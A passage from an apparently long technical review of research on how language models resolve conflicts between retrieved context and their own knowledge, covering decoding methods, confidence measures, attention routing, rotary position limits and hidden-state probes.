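At $\tau = 0$ the model ignores the document, at $\tau = 1$ it decodes normally, and above 1 it amplifies the document's influence. Context-aware decoding with $a = 1$ corresponds to $\tau = 2$. The earlier methods mostly keep $\tau$ above 1, so they can't move back towards the answer the model would give without the document. If the document has already made a wrong answer the most likely one, any value above 1 increases that answer's lead.

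Their own method, adaptive regime routing, compares the highest probability in each run. $\tau$ rises above 1 if the model is more decisive with the document and falls below 1 if it is less decisive. The divergence sets the size of the change.

To test this, the researchers first identified which facts each model had learned, then paired those facts with right or wrong documents. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct answer.

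| Model | Method | Only document right | Only model right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Ordinary decoding | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama3-8B | Context-aware decoding | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| Llama3-8B | AdaCAD | 51.5 | 3.3 | 48.5 |
| Llama3-8B | Adaptive routing | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary decoding | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Context-aware decoding | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
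| Qwen2.5-7B | AdaCAD | 81.3 | 0.8 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Adaptive routing | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |

Routing was the only method that often kept a right answer when the document was wrong, though it still failed at least two times out of three. It also lowered Qwen's accuracy on Natural Questions, an ordinary test with reliable passages, from 60.4% to 48.4%. This drop isn't visible in the averages.

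The scores for context-aware decoding overstate how often it chose the wrong fact, because strong amplification also distorts the length of answers, and exact matching counts those answers as errors. For example, Qwen shortened "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander", and Llama copied whole sentences from the document.

In the earlier example, the model's highest probability is 0.95 without the document and 0.55 with it, so the routing rule shifts probability back towards the old answer, and the new answer's probability drops from 0.45 to about 0.34. This is right in the Lyon case and wrong in the news report case. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only these numbers can get both right.

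### A prior on the context

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, turned this problem into a general argument in October 2026. They score systems by right answers minus wrong ones, and call the share of contexts that give the right answer $\pi$. Any rule that ignores $\pi$ has an average score of

$$S(\pi) = \pi\, S(1) + (1-\pi)\, S(0)$$

where $S(1)$ is its score when every context is right and $S(0)$ its score when every context is wrong. This is a straight line. For example, a system that always repeats the document scores 80 points per 100 questions if 90% of documents are right, and −80 if 10% are. A system that ignores documents and is right 60% of the time always scores 20. Repeating the document is better only when more than 60% of documents are right, so someone who knows $\pi$ can choose the better rule for each collection. The best achievable score therefore follows a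 curve that no single line can beat, and any fixed rule falls below it wherever that rule is not the best choice.

They also argue that divergence can reveal a conflict between the document and the model, but not which of them is right. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the document is right and the model wrong depend on how often each is right in such conflicts, and on evidence that would differ depending on which is right. Divergence doesn't provide such evidence because it is symmetric, meaning it stays the same if you swap the two sets of probabilities.

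To test this, Pham and Tran built GRACE, a benchmark of questions about facts from Wikidata. Each question comes with four versions of its context: one with the right facts, one with a needed fact missing, one with that fact replaced by a false one, and one with both the true and the false fact. Since only the context changes, it accounts for any difference in score between versions.

The results fit the argument. With false contexts, AdaCAD's average weight was nearly the same whether Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly without the context (0.375) or not (0.367). In 267 false-context cases where the model could answer correctly without the context, an ordinary prompt led to a wrong answer in 19.9%, context-aware decoding in 47.9% and AdaCAD in 69.7%. Each method was right in only 11–13% of these cases, so amplifying the context's influence mostly turned abstentions into errors. With the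 right context, AdaCAD had the highest score of all the methods.

### Building the missing parts

Pham and Tran's system has the model write short notes on what it knows about the question and the facts in the context. The model does this six times, because a model tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true. The language model then reads the context and the notes, and reports separately what each supports.

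A second trained component, the selector, gives each candidate answer a probability $P$. It learned from data in which a quarter of the contexts were right, so $\pi_0 = 0.25$. The operator supplies the expected share $\pi$ for the new setting, and the system adjusts the answers that come from the context:

$$\log\frac{P'}{1-P'} = \log\frac{P}{1-P} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}$$

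An answer that has a 40% probability under the original assumption has an 86% probability if three-quarters of contexts are right, and 18% if only a tenth are. The system gives the most probable answer if its probability is above 50%, and otherwise abstains.

The table shows the difference, in points per 100 questions, from an ordinary prompt that lets the model use both the context and its own knowledge. ClashEval is the earlier test with altered documents, and Housing Statute QA asks yes-or-no questions about housing law. Pham and Tran wrote down their predictions before running these two tests.

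| Test | Model | Ordinary prompt | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE, all contexts | Qwen3.5-35B | 22.6 | 45.3 |
| GRACE, all contexts | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.5 | 35.0 |
| GRACE, false contexts | Qwen3.5-35B | −63.9 | 17.9 |
| GRACE, false contexts | Llama-3.1-8B | −19.1 | −4.1 |
| ClashEval | Llama-3.1-8B | −40.2 | −29.1 |
| Housing Statute QA | Qwen3.5-35B | 11.4 | 2.0 |

The researchers also mixed correct and false contexts in different proportions and told the system what share were correct. When half were correct, the system beat the best other method by 21.3 points with Qwen and 4.4 with Llama. The lead disappeared as the share approached 100%, where following the context is already the best rule. Removing the notes lowered the score most, by 21.7 points with Qwen and 14.4 with Llama.

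The other two tests are less encouraging. On ClashEval, the system beat every other method that modifies Llama's decoding or trains it to handle conflicts, but it would have done better to abstain on every question, which scores 0. The problem was that its selector, which had learned from database facts, was overconfident. It gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. The prior that a document was right was also too high, at 25% when only about 11% were. A method that ignored the document and abstained on 62% of the questions scored −9.5. On the housing questions, the model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, so its notes added little and the system did worse than the ordinary prompt.

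Pham and Tran conclude that the selector may need retraining for each new type of question. Their method also requires the operator to find $\pi$. The operator could estimate it by checking a sample of past documents, but the estimate fails if an attacker later adds false ones. With a single $\pi$, the method treats the calendar and a stranger's email as equally reliable, so an office assistant would need a separate $\pi$ for each source.

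### What a confidence rating reflects

All of this depends on the model's confidence reflecting what it knows. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this with 200 questions, half about very well-known subjects and half about obscure ones. Each of eight model configurations was given a false claim about each subject, reasoned about it and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. For five of the configurations, the table shows how closely these ratings correlated with the subject's fame, measured by Wikipedia page views, and with whether the model knew the answer before seeing the claim.

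| Model | Fame of the subject | Knew the answer before |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The ratings of the last three models followed fame more closely than knowledge. Models tended to answer 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, where fame made no difference, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.134 with knowledge, so knowledge accounted for about 2% of their variation.

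These figures probably make the ratings look worse than they are. The models gave the ratings after reading the false claim, and some prompts told them to answer only from the document, so a high rating could express confidence in the document. The two columns also use different kinds of correlation, so small gaps between them are hard to interpret. The ratings were still somewhat informative. On obscure subjects, they averaged 2.98 when a model adopted the false claim and 4.42 when it gave the right answer.

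When a fact can change, the fame of its subject is a poor guide to whether a model should rely on its memory. A model's training data may include thousands of mentions of PayPal and its chief executive from before Lores took over, so the model could be most confident where its answer is out of date.

### Confident answers that give way

Agreement across samples has a different weakness, which is that a model can give the same answer every time and still abandon it when the context is misleading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. For instance, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until the prompt showed other agents agreeing on Jacob Palis.

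Xu and colleagues suggest that an answer is more stable when the model also knows related facts, such as other details of Viana's career. Their measure, neighbour-consistency belief, multiplies the share of right answers to the main question, $p_0$, by the geometric mean of the shares for $m$ related questions:

$$S = p_0\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i\right)^{1/m}$$

If the model always answers the main question and two of four related questions correctly, but gets the other two right only half the time, its score is 0.71.

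They tested the measure on facts that the models had answered correctly every time. They tried to mislead the models with other agents that gave or hinted at a wrong answer, and with misleading texts from sources such as blogs and academic papers. The table shows how much accuracy fell, in percent, under pressure from other agents, for the 35% of facts with the lowest scores and the 35% with the highest.

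| Model | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 22.6 | 11.3 |
| OLMo2-32B | 28.3 | 18.7 |

Related knowledge therefore helps to predict which answers a model will keep, but models often changed even the best-supported ones. The losses are much smaller than the fall to 33.8%, so that figure reflects stronger pressure than one piece of misleading context usually applies. Asking the model to reconsider its reply reduced the loss for Qwen3's low-scoring facts from 28.8% to 16.0%. Reasoning before answering helped less consistently, and raised Qwen2.5's loss from 25.7% to 31.6%.

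A model can be right to change its answer under pressure, since other people's answers can be good evidence. But in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, departing from Bayes' rule. The models also became more confident in their first answer and more reluctant to change it. A confidence score can therefore depend on the conversation as well as on what the model knows.

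Training can make answers more stable. Xu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts it hadn't known, then trained it to give the same answer whatever text surrounded the question. Its accuracy under pressure was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. But they used only facts that don't change. A model trained this way on the name of PayPal's chief executive might keep giving that name after reading that someone else has the job.

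## Can changing attention make a model use the right information?

Context-aware decoding and similar methods adjust a model's word probabilities after it has processed the prompt. Changing attention intervenes earlier, by altering how much each part of the prompt contributes to the answer. This can help only if the error comes from attending to the wrong text. *When Context Changes*, a September 2026 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether errors involving outdated information have this cause.

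### Errors that return an old value

In the simplest task, the prompt gives a variable several values in turn, separated by unrelated lines, and the model has to report the latest. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect when the variable had only one value. When there were older values too, 331 of its 333 errors were an old value of the right variable. With two old values, accuracy fell from 91% in prompts of 20 lines to 70% in prompts of 80 lines. With eight, it fell from 51% to 38%. Errors were therefore more common in longer prompts, but rare without old values.

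Larger models could handle more updates. GPT-4o gave an old value in 7 of 50 prompts that each contained 64 old values. In a separate test with 256 old values, it gave an old value in 32 of 36 cases, even when it reasoned briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly.

In the study's dialogues about preferences, the late mentions of an old value were ambiguous, so the researchers reworded them to state that the value was no longer current. When the mention was near the question, this raised Qwen's accuracy from 12.3% to 62.5%, so the ambiguous wording had caused many of the errors. Even with the clear wording, moving the mention from far away to near the question raised the share of answers that gave the old value from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old values in either position.

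### Frontier models and long logs

Current models still fail to work out the latest state from a long chain of changes. The researchers wrote logs for a warehouse and a software build system, each with 16 slots that hold numbered items. Each of 2,048 operations rearranges the items in two, three or four slots, unless the log marks it as aborted or a test. The model has to name the item that ends up in a particular slot.

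GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Another nine of Opus's runs reached the output limit without an answer. Both models were right all 40 times when the prompt gave the final contents of the slots instead of the log.

That comparison does not isolate the effect of outdated information, because giving the model the final contents also removes the need to calculate them. In one failed run, Opus correctly traced the item back through 210 moves, then misread one operation. At that rate, a full log would require tracing about 280 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.8% of the time would finish without an error in only 57% of cases, close to the 58% of completed runs that Opus got right. After so many moves, most items have probably been in most slots, so a wrong answer would probably name an earlier occupant of the slot, as Opus's did, whatever caused the error.

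Finding the relevant operations seems to be part of the difficulty. Sol failed all four pilot cases with the full log and solved all four once the researchers removed the operations that did not affect the answer. In another small test, Opus was right in 12 of 17 cases when some operations took effect only after a confirmation on a later line, and in 16 of 17 when each operation's effect was written on the same line. This difference could be due to chance.

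More ordinary updates caused few problems. When four reasoning models had to book venues or schedule meetings under changing requirements, each found the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining replies failed, were cut off or were in the wrong format.

### The current value is still in the hidden state

A model that answers with an old value may have lost the current one, or may still have it but not select it. To find out which, the researchers trained a probe to identify the current value, out of 21 possible values, from the last layer's hidden state at the point where the answer begins. They tested the probe on dialogues that were not in its training data.

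When the models answered with an old value, the probes still gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave it only 3.2–6.4%. After adjusting for prompt length, the real probes gave the current value a probability about 7 points lower on these errors than on correct answers, so the information was slightly weaker but still there.

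The researchers could also still change the answer at the last layer. They steered the hidden state towards the current value, using the direction the probe had learned. This removed the original error more often than an equally large random change did, by 39.5 percentage points in Qwen and 69.5 in Llama. But they had to know the right answer to choose the direction, so this tests the mechanism and doesn't provide a remedy.

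### Where attention goes

The study uses the term attention drift for attention that favours old values over the current one. If $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{current}}$ are the total attention weights on each at the point where the answer begins, the old values' share is

$$\rho_{\text{old}} = \frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{current}}}$$

In Qwen, this share was 19.4 points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama, the difference was only 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Five models also shifted attention towards old values when a prompt contained a conflicting update, even when they answered correctly.

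To test whether attention causes the errors, the researchers took 120 prompts that Qwen had got wrong and made a matching version of each that it got right. The matching version assigned the earlier values to other variables, so they no longer competed with the current one. They then copied one component at a time from the successful run into the failed run. With $g$ as the current value's score minus the old value's score, they measured how much of the difference this restored:

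$$R = 100 \times \frac{g_{\text{replaced}} - g_{\text{failed}}}{g_{\text{successful}} - g_{\text{failed}}}$$

| Component copied from the successful run | Average share restored (%) |
|---|---|
| Hidden states in early and middle layers | −0.5 |
| Hidden states in late layers | 78.1 |
| Keys of the old values | 49.2 |
| Key of the current value | −21.3 |
| Query at the end of the prompt | 11.2 |

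The late hidden states may restore so much because they already contain the successful run's answer. The result for the old values' keys is more informative, as it suggests that Qwen fails largely because the old values match the question too well. Copying the current value's key made the answer worse, perhaps because that key didn't have to be as distinctive when nothing competed with it.

The researchers could examine individual attention heads more closely in Pythia-160M, a very small model that makes the same kind of error. Removing the heads that favoured old values corrected 38.4% of the errors in new examples, compared with an average of 8.7% for random heads from the same layers. Copying the update's key from a successful run fixed 92.8% of failures when the question came straight after the update, but only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation, including a later mention of the old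 value, came between them.

### How old values can outweigh the current one

The study explains these errors with a simplified model that has one attention head. The head copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. Suppose the current value has a score of 1 and each of $k$ old values has a score of 0. The softmax formula then gives the current value a probability of

$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{e^1}{e^1 + k e^0} = \frac{e}{e+k}$$

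The current value's share of attention falls from 0.73 with one old value to 0.40 with four and 0.25 with eight. Its own score never changes, so the model can keep the information and still become less likely to use it. Unrelated text also reduces attention to the old and current values, but by the same proportion, so the odds between them stay the same.

The calculation does not fully explain the errors, because the software in the experiments always picked the most likely next token. With four old values, each gets a weight of only 0.15, so the current value, at 0.40, would still be the most likely. A wrong answer requires either that a single old value score higher than the current one or that later layers combine the old values. Measurements in Pythia support the first explanation. In one attention head, the current value led the strongest old value by an average of 1.70 points when the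 answer was right, and trailed it by 0.26 when the answer was an old value. In another head, it led by 1.86 when the answer was right and trailed by 6.31 when the answer was an old value. More old values give more chances for one of them to outscore the current value.

Processing order adds to the problem because a language model computes each token's key only from that token and the text before it. The key for "Room A" in Monday's invitation is therefore the same whether or not a correction follows on Tuesday. Any signal to attend to the correction instead must come from the newer message's key or from the query.

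### Redirecting attention to the current value

The study's remedy, attention routing, changes the scores directly. Let $C$ be the positions of the current value in the prompt and $O$ the positions of the old ones. In selected heads, the method replaces each score $s_j$ at the end of the prompt with

$$s'_j = \begin{cases} s_j + \beta & \text{if } j \text{ is in } C \\ s_j - \beta & \text{if } j \text{ is in } O \\ s_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

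In the example with four old values, $\beta = 1$ raises the current value's score to 2 and lowers each old value's to −1, so the current value's share of attention rises from 0.40 to 0.83. An adaptive version sets $\beta$ for each prompt so that the ratio of attention on the current value to attention on the old values reaches a target, unless that would exceed a maximum bias. A fixed version uses the same $\beta$ for every prompt.

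The table gives accuracy in percent on 960 test dialogues per model. The reminder states the current value in a sentence before the question.

| Model | Version | No change | Routing | Reminder | Old-value errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Adaptive | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 | 678 of 711 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Adaptive | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 | 514 of 541 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 | 395 of 467 |
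| Mistral-7B | Adaptive | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 | 564 of 674 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Adaptive | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 407 of 455 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 37.6 | 68.9 | 88.0 | 208 of 487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fixed | 40.5 | 41.7 | 98.5 | 13 of 491 |

Routing kept at least 98% of the answers that were already right. Changing attention at random positions had almost no effect, and reversing the bias lowered accuracy in every model. These results and the component replacements are together good evidence that attention helps determine which value these models give.

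Routing is less convincing as a practical remedy. It beat the reminder in the two Llama models and Gemma, but lost in all three Qwen models and Mistral. Anyone can add a reminder, whereas routing requires access to the model's internals and labelled examples for choosing the heads. The poor result for Qwen2.5-14B may be due to its settings, since it used only eight heads and a fixed bias, while Qwen2.5-3B used 32 heads and an adaptive bias. But routing also did no better than chance in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so it does not work reliably even within one model family.

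Routing also requires identifying the current value before redirecting attention to it. In this study, a program found the value using the dialogues' fixed sentence patterns, and it could have answered the question itself. The program was also written to ignore ambiguous reminders, so part of the gain comes from imposing the researchers' interpretation of them. An office assistant would first need a reliable way to recognise that Tuesday's message replaces Monday's, and it could then tell the model so directly.

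### Earlier ways of steering attention

The idea of steering attention to chosen text goes back to PASTA, a method introduced in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023). It is designed to work like bold type for a language model. A user marks part of the prompt, and in selected heads PASTA multiplies the attention weights of all other tokens by 0.01, then rescales the weights to add up to one. This has the same effect as adding about 4.6 to the marked tokens' scores, so routing is closely related to PASTA.

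In one test, the prompt stated that a person previously had one profession and now had another. LLaMA-7B gave the new profession a higher probability than the old one 58.5% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 57.7% with asterisks around the new fact and 98.8% when PASTA directed attention to that fact. The researchers had used other tasks to choose which attention heads to adjust, so the method did not depend on training examples from this one.

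Emphasis can also draw attention away from text the model needs. Emphasizing an instruction to give a person's occupation in a particular format raised the rate at which GPT-J followed the format from 28.8% to 91.5%. But the rate at which it gave the right occupation in that format fell from 25.1% to 18.6%.

PASTA needs a person to mark the right text. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) has the model pick out the key sentence first and then steers attention to it. But if the model picks Monday's invitation, steering would reinforce the mistake. PASTA's search for which attention heads to steer takes about two hours, while the procedure in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) takes one or two minutes.

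Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, developed a method that does not need to know where the answer is. They found that Vicuna-7B gave more attention to documents at the beginning and end of the prompt, even after they shuffled the documents. They treated attention as the sum of a document's relevance and a bias for its position, and measured the bias by putting the same dummy document in each position:

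$$\text{relevance}(d) \approx \text{attention}(d, k) - \text{attention}(\text{dummy}, k) + \text{constant}$$

When the right document was in the middle of 20, ranking the documents by the model's raw attention put it in the top three 20.5% of the time. Subtracting the position bias raised this to 68.3%, so the model's attention already contained a useful signal about relevance. Redistributing attention according to the corrected values improved answers by 6 to 15 points when the right document was in the middle.

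This method requires extra runs of the model for every position, and the bias it removes is less of a problem in newer models, at least for simple searches. It also would not settle the question about the meeting room, because Monday's invitation is just as relevant as Tuesday's correction.

### Finding text and choosing between versions

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that copy information from a long prompt. They planted a sentence in unrelated text and counted how often each head attended most to the token in that sentence that the model was about to write. In every model they examined, only about 3–6% of heads did this for at least a tenth of the planted tokens. Blocking 50 of these retrieval heads lowered every model's score on the test to below 50, while blocking random heads lowered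 scores much less.

When the models invented an answer, these heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt. In other errors, the heads were active but attended to the wrong passage. This resembles choosing an old value, where the model finds a matching statement but not the current one.

Making retrieval heads stronger might not help a model choose current information over outdated information. *When Context Changes* ranked Qwen's heads by how well they copied a single value and by how strongly they favoured the latest of several values. The two rankings were unrelated (correlation −0.02), and only two of the top eight heads for choosing the latest value were among the top 16 for copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) also points out that the copying test can miss useful heads that find text by its meaning and do not copy it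 word for word.

### Sparse attention

Developers can also change attention when they build a model. In ordinary attention, every token can attend to all the tokens before it, so the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. Sparse attention limits each token to a selection. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small component, the lightning indexer, that first gives each earlier token $s$ a score for the current token $t$:

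$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

Here $j$ runs over the indexer's own small attention heads, $w_{t,j}$ is each head's weight, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is about one token in 49 for a prompt of 100,000 tokens.

Limiting a layer's attention to the tokens its indexer selects could reduce dilution. A token with a lead of 5 gets 0.15% of the attention among 100,000 equal distractors, but 6.8% if only 2,047 of them remain. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the indexer keeps the highest-scoring tokens, so the strongest competitors remain. Selection also creates a new risk, because the layer cannot attend to evidence that the indexer leaves out.

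We have no particular reason to expect sparse attention to help a model choose better between old and new information. According to *IndexCache* (2026), the indexer first learns to imitate the model's full attention. If full attention gives more weight to Monday's message, the indexer will probably rank that message highly too, and 2,048 tokens are more than enough to include both versions.

Recent work on this design has mainly tried to make it faster without losing accuracy. *Multi-layer Indexer* (Bikel, 2026) made DeepSeek-V3.2 generate text up to 14.5% faster than IndexCache did, with accuracy within a few points on three sets of long-context tests. *SPIN* (2026) raised the output speed of DeepSeek-V4 by 13.9% with comparable accuracy. Both papers compare one form of sparse attention with another, so neither shows that sparse attention uses evidence better than full attention does.

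Another change, gating, adds a learned filter to the attention layer. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which gating cut the share of attention on the first token from 47% to less than 5%. Some heads attend to the first token when a model invents an answer, but reducing that attention may not help them find the evidence. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* describes such tokens as placeholders that let a head avoid mixing in other text when it has nothing to contribute, so attention on the first token may be a sign that the head has found nothing.

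### The limits of rotary position encoding

A model could prefer the newer of two statements simply because it is closer to the question, if attention reliably favoured nearby text. Most open models encode position with rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which treats queries and keys as pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score between a query and a key at distance $m$ is then a sum of waves:

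$$s(m) = \sum_b w_b \cos(m\theta_b + \psi_b)$$

Each pair $b$ has its own rotation speed $\theta_b$, while the content of the two tokens sets the size $w_b$ and starting angle $\psi_b$. *When Context Changes* gives an example with a single wave that repeats every ten tokens. If the current value is one token away and the old value is five away, attention favours the current value by about 6 to 1. Moving both five tokens further away makes attention favour the old value by the same ratio, although their order is the same.

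Real models combine many waves, but *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, May 2026) proves that the problem remains as prompts grow. The chance that attention fails to favour a nearer token over a much more distant one approaches 50%. So does the chance that, of two tokens, the one that scores higher at one position scores lower at another. Slowing the rotations, as developers of long-context models often do, makes it easier to tell tokens apart but harder to tell positions apart. In experiments, using many heads and layers did not overcome these limits.

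This may help explain why small models lost accuracy even when researchers masked all the filler between the evidence and the question. Models with RoPE can still use long prompts, though. Llama-3.1-8B uses RoPE and could recite almost all the problems in that study. A model can also learn from words such as "moved to" that a message is an update, so it does not have to rely on distance alone.

A follow-up, *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026), showed that the two weaknesses affect different tasks. Over a prompt of 32,768 tokens, Llama 3's fastest pair of numbers makes more than 5,000 turns, and its slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn. The fast pairs help attention distinguish neighbouring positions, but they can also reverse which of two tokens scores higher. Across 49 test settings, reasoning tasks suffered mainly from such reversals, while retrieval tasks suffered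 mainly from scores that hardly differed between neighbouring positions.

Developers can therefore adjust the fast pairs to suit the task, without further training. The largest accuracy gains observed were 20 points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama-3.1-8B, but a setting that helps with one kind of task may harm the other. New encodings may ease this trade-off. In *Beyond Real*, Liu and colleagues restore a part of the rotary calculation that the standard version discards. They report better results on long-context tests, with gains that grow with prompt length.

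## Does the model represent the right answer when it gives the wrong one?

Changes to attention affect which text a model draws on, while other remedies work with the resulting hidden states. In the study of old values, a probe could usually read the current value from the hidden states even when the model answered with an old one. In the layer readouts for transferred players, the new club sometimes ranked first until the last few layers. If hidden states generally encode whether evidence is sufficient, missing or contradictory, the error occurs when the model turns that information into an answer. Software could then read the information and act on it, or steer the hidden state until the answer fits the evidence.

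The weak point is that a model may make no use of what a probe can read in its hidden states.

### Locating evidence without reporting it

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) called this gap "know but don't tell" in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*. They tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on two tasks. In one, the model was given 100 pairs of long random codes and had to return the code paired with a given key. In the other, it was given 30 documents and had to answer a question using the one that contained the answer. For each layer, they trained a probe to predict the position of the right pair or document from the hidden state of the prompt's last token.

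The best layer's probe identified the correct code's position almost perfectly, even when the model gave a wrong code. With the documents, the probe was right more often than the model's answers at every position. Evidence in the middle of the prompt took more layers to locate, and the model's answers were less accurate for positions where the probe peaked in a later layer.

However, the probe's task is easier than the model's, because the probe only has to pick one of 100 positions, while the model has to copy out a long random code. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could locate a document and still fail to use its content in an answer.

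### Reading whether the evidence is sufficient

A more useful probe would indicate what to do next. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, trained one to recognise sufficient, insufficient and conflicting evidence before the model writes anything. They took 2,391 questions from three public datasets and made three versions of each, or 7,173 items in all, always with five documents:

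- Sufficient: the document with the answer and four others that a word-matching search returned.
- Insufficient: five documents from the search, none with the answer.
- Conflicting: the document with the answer, a copy that gives a different answer, and three others.

Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced the names in the documents with invented ones, so the models could not answer from what they had learned in training. Without documents, the models scored 24–36%, close to the 33% expected from chance.

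The classifier is a probe that reads the hidden state of the prompt's last token and labels the evidence as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting. For each of 16 models, the researchers used one set of questions to choose the best layer and another to test the classifier. The table gives results in percent for eight of the models. The best prompt is the most accurate of several that told the model to answer, refuse or report a conflict. A false answer means the classifier labelled insufficient or conflicting evidence as sufficient.

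| Model | Accuracy: best prompt | Accuracy: classifier | False answers: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-Tiny-90M | 35 | 69 | 13 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 36 | 75 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34 | 82 | 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 80 | 89 | 8 |
| Granite-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55 | 88 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50 | 91 | 8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 67 | 90 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82 | 82 | 7 |

In almost all the models, hidden states gave better results than features based on attention weights. This makes sense, since attention weights show which documents a model drew on, while hidden states also contain what it computed from them. The signal was usually strongest in the middle layers.

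The classifier had an advantage over the prompts in this comparison because it was trained on about 5,000 labelled items, while the prompts included none. Several of the models had not been trained to follow instructions and answered every question. Replies were also limited to 64 tokens, except those from gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model, which had a limit of 1,024. On that model, the best prompt matched the classifier. A model that reasons first may therefore be able to state information that the others hold in their hidden states but don't express, although one model is too few to be sure.

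### What the classifier may have learned

Huq and colleagues' data leaves the classifier some shortcuts. In every conflicting item, two of the five documents are nearly identical, so the classifier could succeed by detecting a near-copy without recognizing that the two disagree. In the insufficient items, the document about the subject is missing, which is much easier to detect than a contract clause whose key term has a special definition elsewhere.

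The controls do not rule out these shortcuts. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 36%, so particular words do not give the labels away, but such a classifier can't easily tell that two documents match. Translating the documents into another language and back left accuracy at 80% or more in two models, but it also leaves similar documents similar. Shuffling the labels before training lowered accuracy to 33%, but that is expected whatever the hidden states contain, because random labels give the classifier nothing to learn. A better control would include two nearly identical documents that agree on the answer.

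Huq and colleagues also tested the classifier, without retraining it, on RAGTruth, a collection of real retrieval examples. Accuracy was 84–92% for four models, but macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight, was only 0.63–0.65. With 91% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.63, the F1 score for the rarer class can be only about 0.3. RAGTruth also has no label for conflicting evidence, so nobody has tested on natural data whether the classifier can detect it.

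Longer prompts also lowered accuracy. When a classifier trained on prompts with five documents was given prompts with 20, its accuracy fell from 84% to 68% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 86% to 81% for Qwen3-4B. Putting the question before the documents lowered accuracy too.

### Does the model use what the classifier reads?

To test whether the signal affects the model, Huq and colleagues copied the hidden state from one item into another with a different label, at the layer the classifier reads. They then checked whether a classifier at later layers gave the first item's label. In models trained to follow instructions, it did so more than 70% of the time when the state came from an insufficient or conflicting item and was copied into a sufficient one. But this mostly shows that the information travels from one layer to the next. Because a classifier scored the result, the test provides little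 evidence about what the model would write.

In a second version, the model wrote a reply after the swap. Between 63% and 83% of replies differed substantially from the originals, and almost none were garbled, so the hidden state does influence the text. But it also carries information about the first item's question and documents, so a different reply may not mean that the model changed its judgement of the evidence.

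Steering models towards refusing or reporting a conflict partly worked. The gains came mainly from changing the output of the layers' feed-forward blocks, although the full hidden state was easier to read. All 80 test items had insufficient or conflicting information, so the test couldn't show whether steering also made models refuse questions they could answer.

### Steering towards the context

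Most work on steering has a simpler aim, which is to make a model follow the prompt when it disagrees with what the model learned in training. Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFocus*, ran models on 1,501 questions twice, once with a passage and an instruction to rely on it, and once with the question alone. The average difference between the hidden states at one layer gives the steering vector:

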